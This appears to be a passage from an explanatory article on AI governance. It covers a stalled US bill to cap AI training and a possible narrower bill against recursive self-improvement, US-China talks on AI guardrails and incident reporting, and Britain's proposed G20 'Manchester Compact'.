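The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. Landes reports that both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the midterm elections of November 2026. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI and could veto a new version. Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority and might attract Republican votes. Such a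 bill would raise the same questions about subsidiaries abroad. It might also be harder to enforce, because outsiders cannot easily see what a company uses its models for.

### Talks between governments

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but not a cap on training. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

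This fits the early steps of MIRI's proposed path. The two governments would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would test ways to verify limits before agreeing on any. The incident channel would be useful for these steps, but neither government has publicly offered to report its companies' training runs.

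On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to seek a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". His office listed its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but did not propose a limit on training. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Britain therefore has no domestic cap to offer as an example.

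The compact would be more useful than an agreement among Western allies because the G20 includes the United States, China and Indonesia. Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese developers have trained models, are not members. If the compact later became a training cap, its members would have to persuade both governments separately to join.
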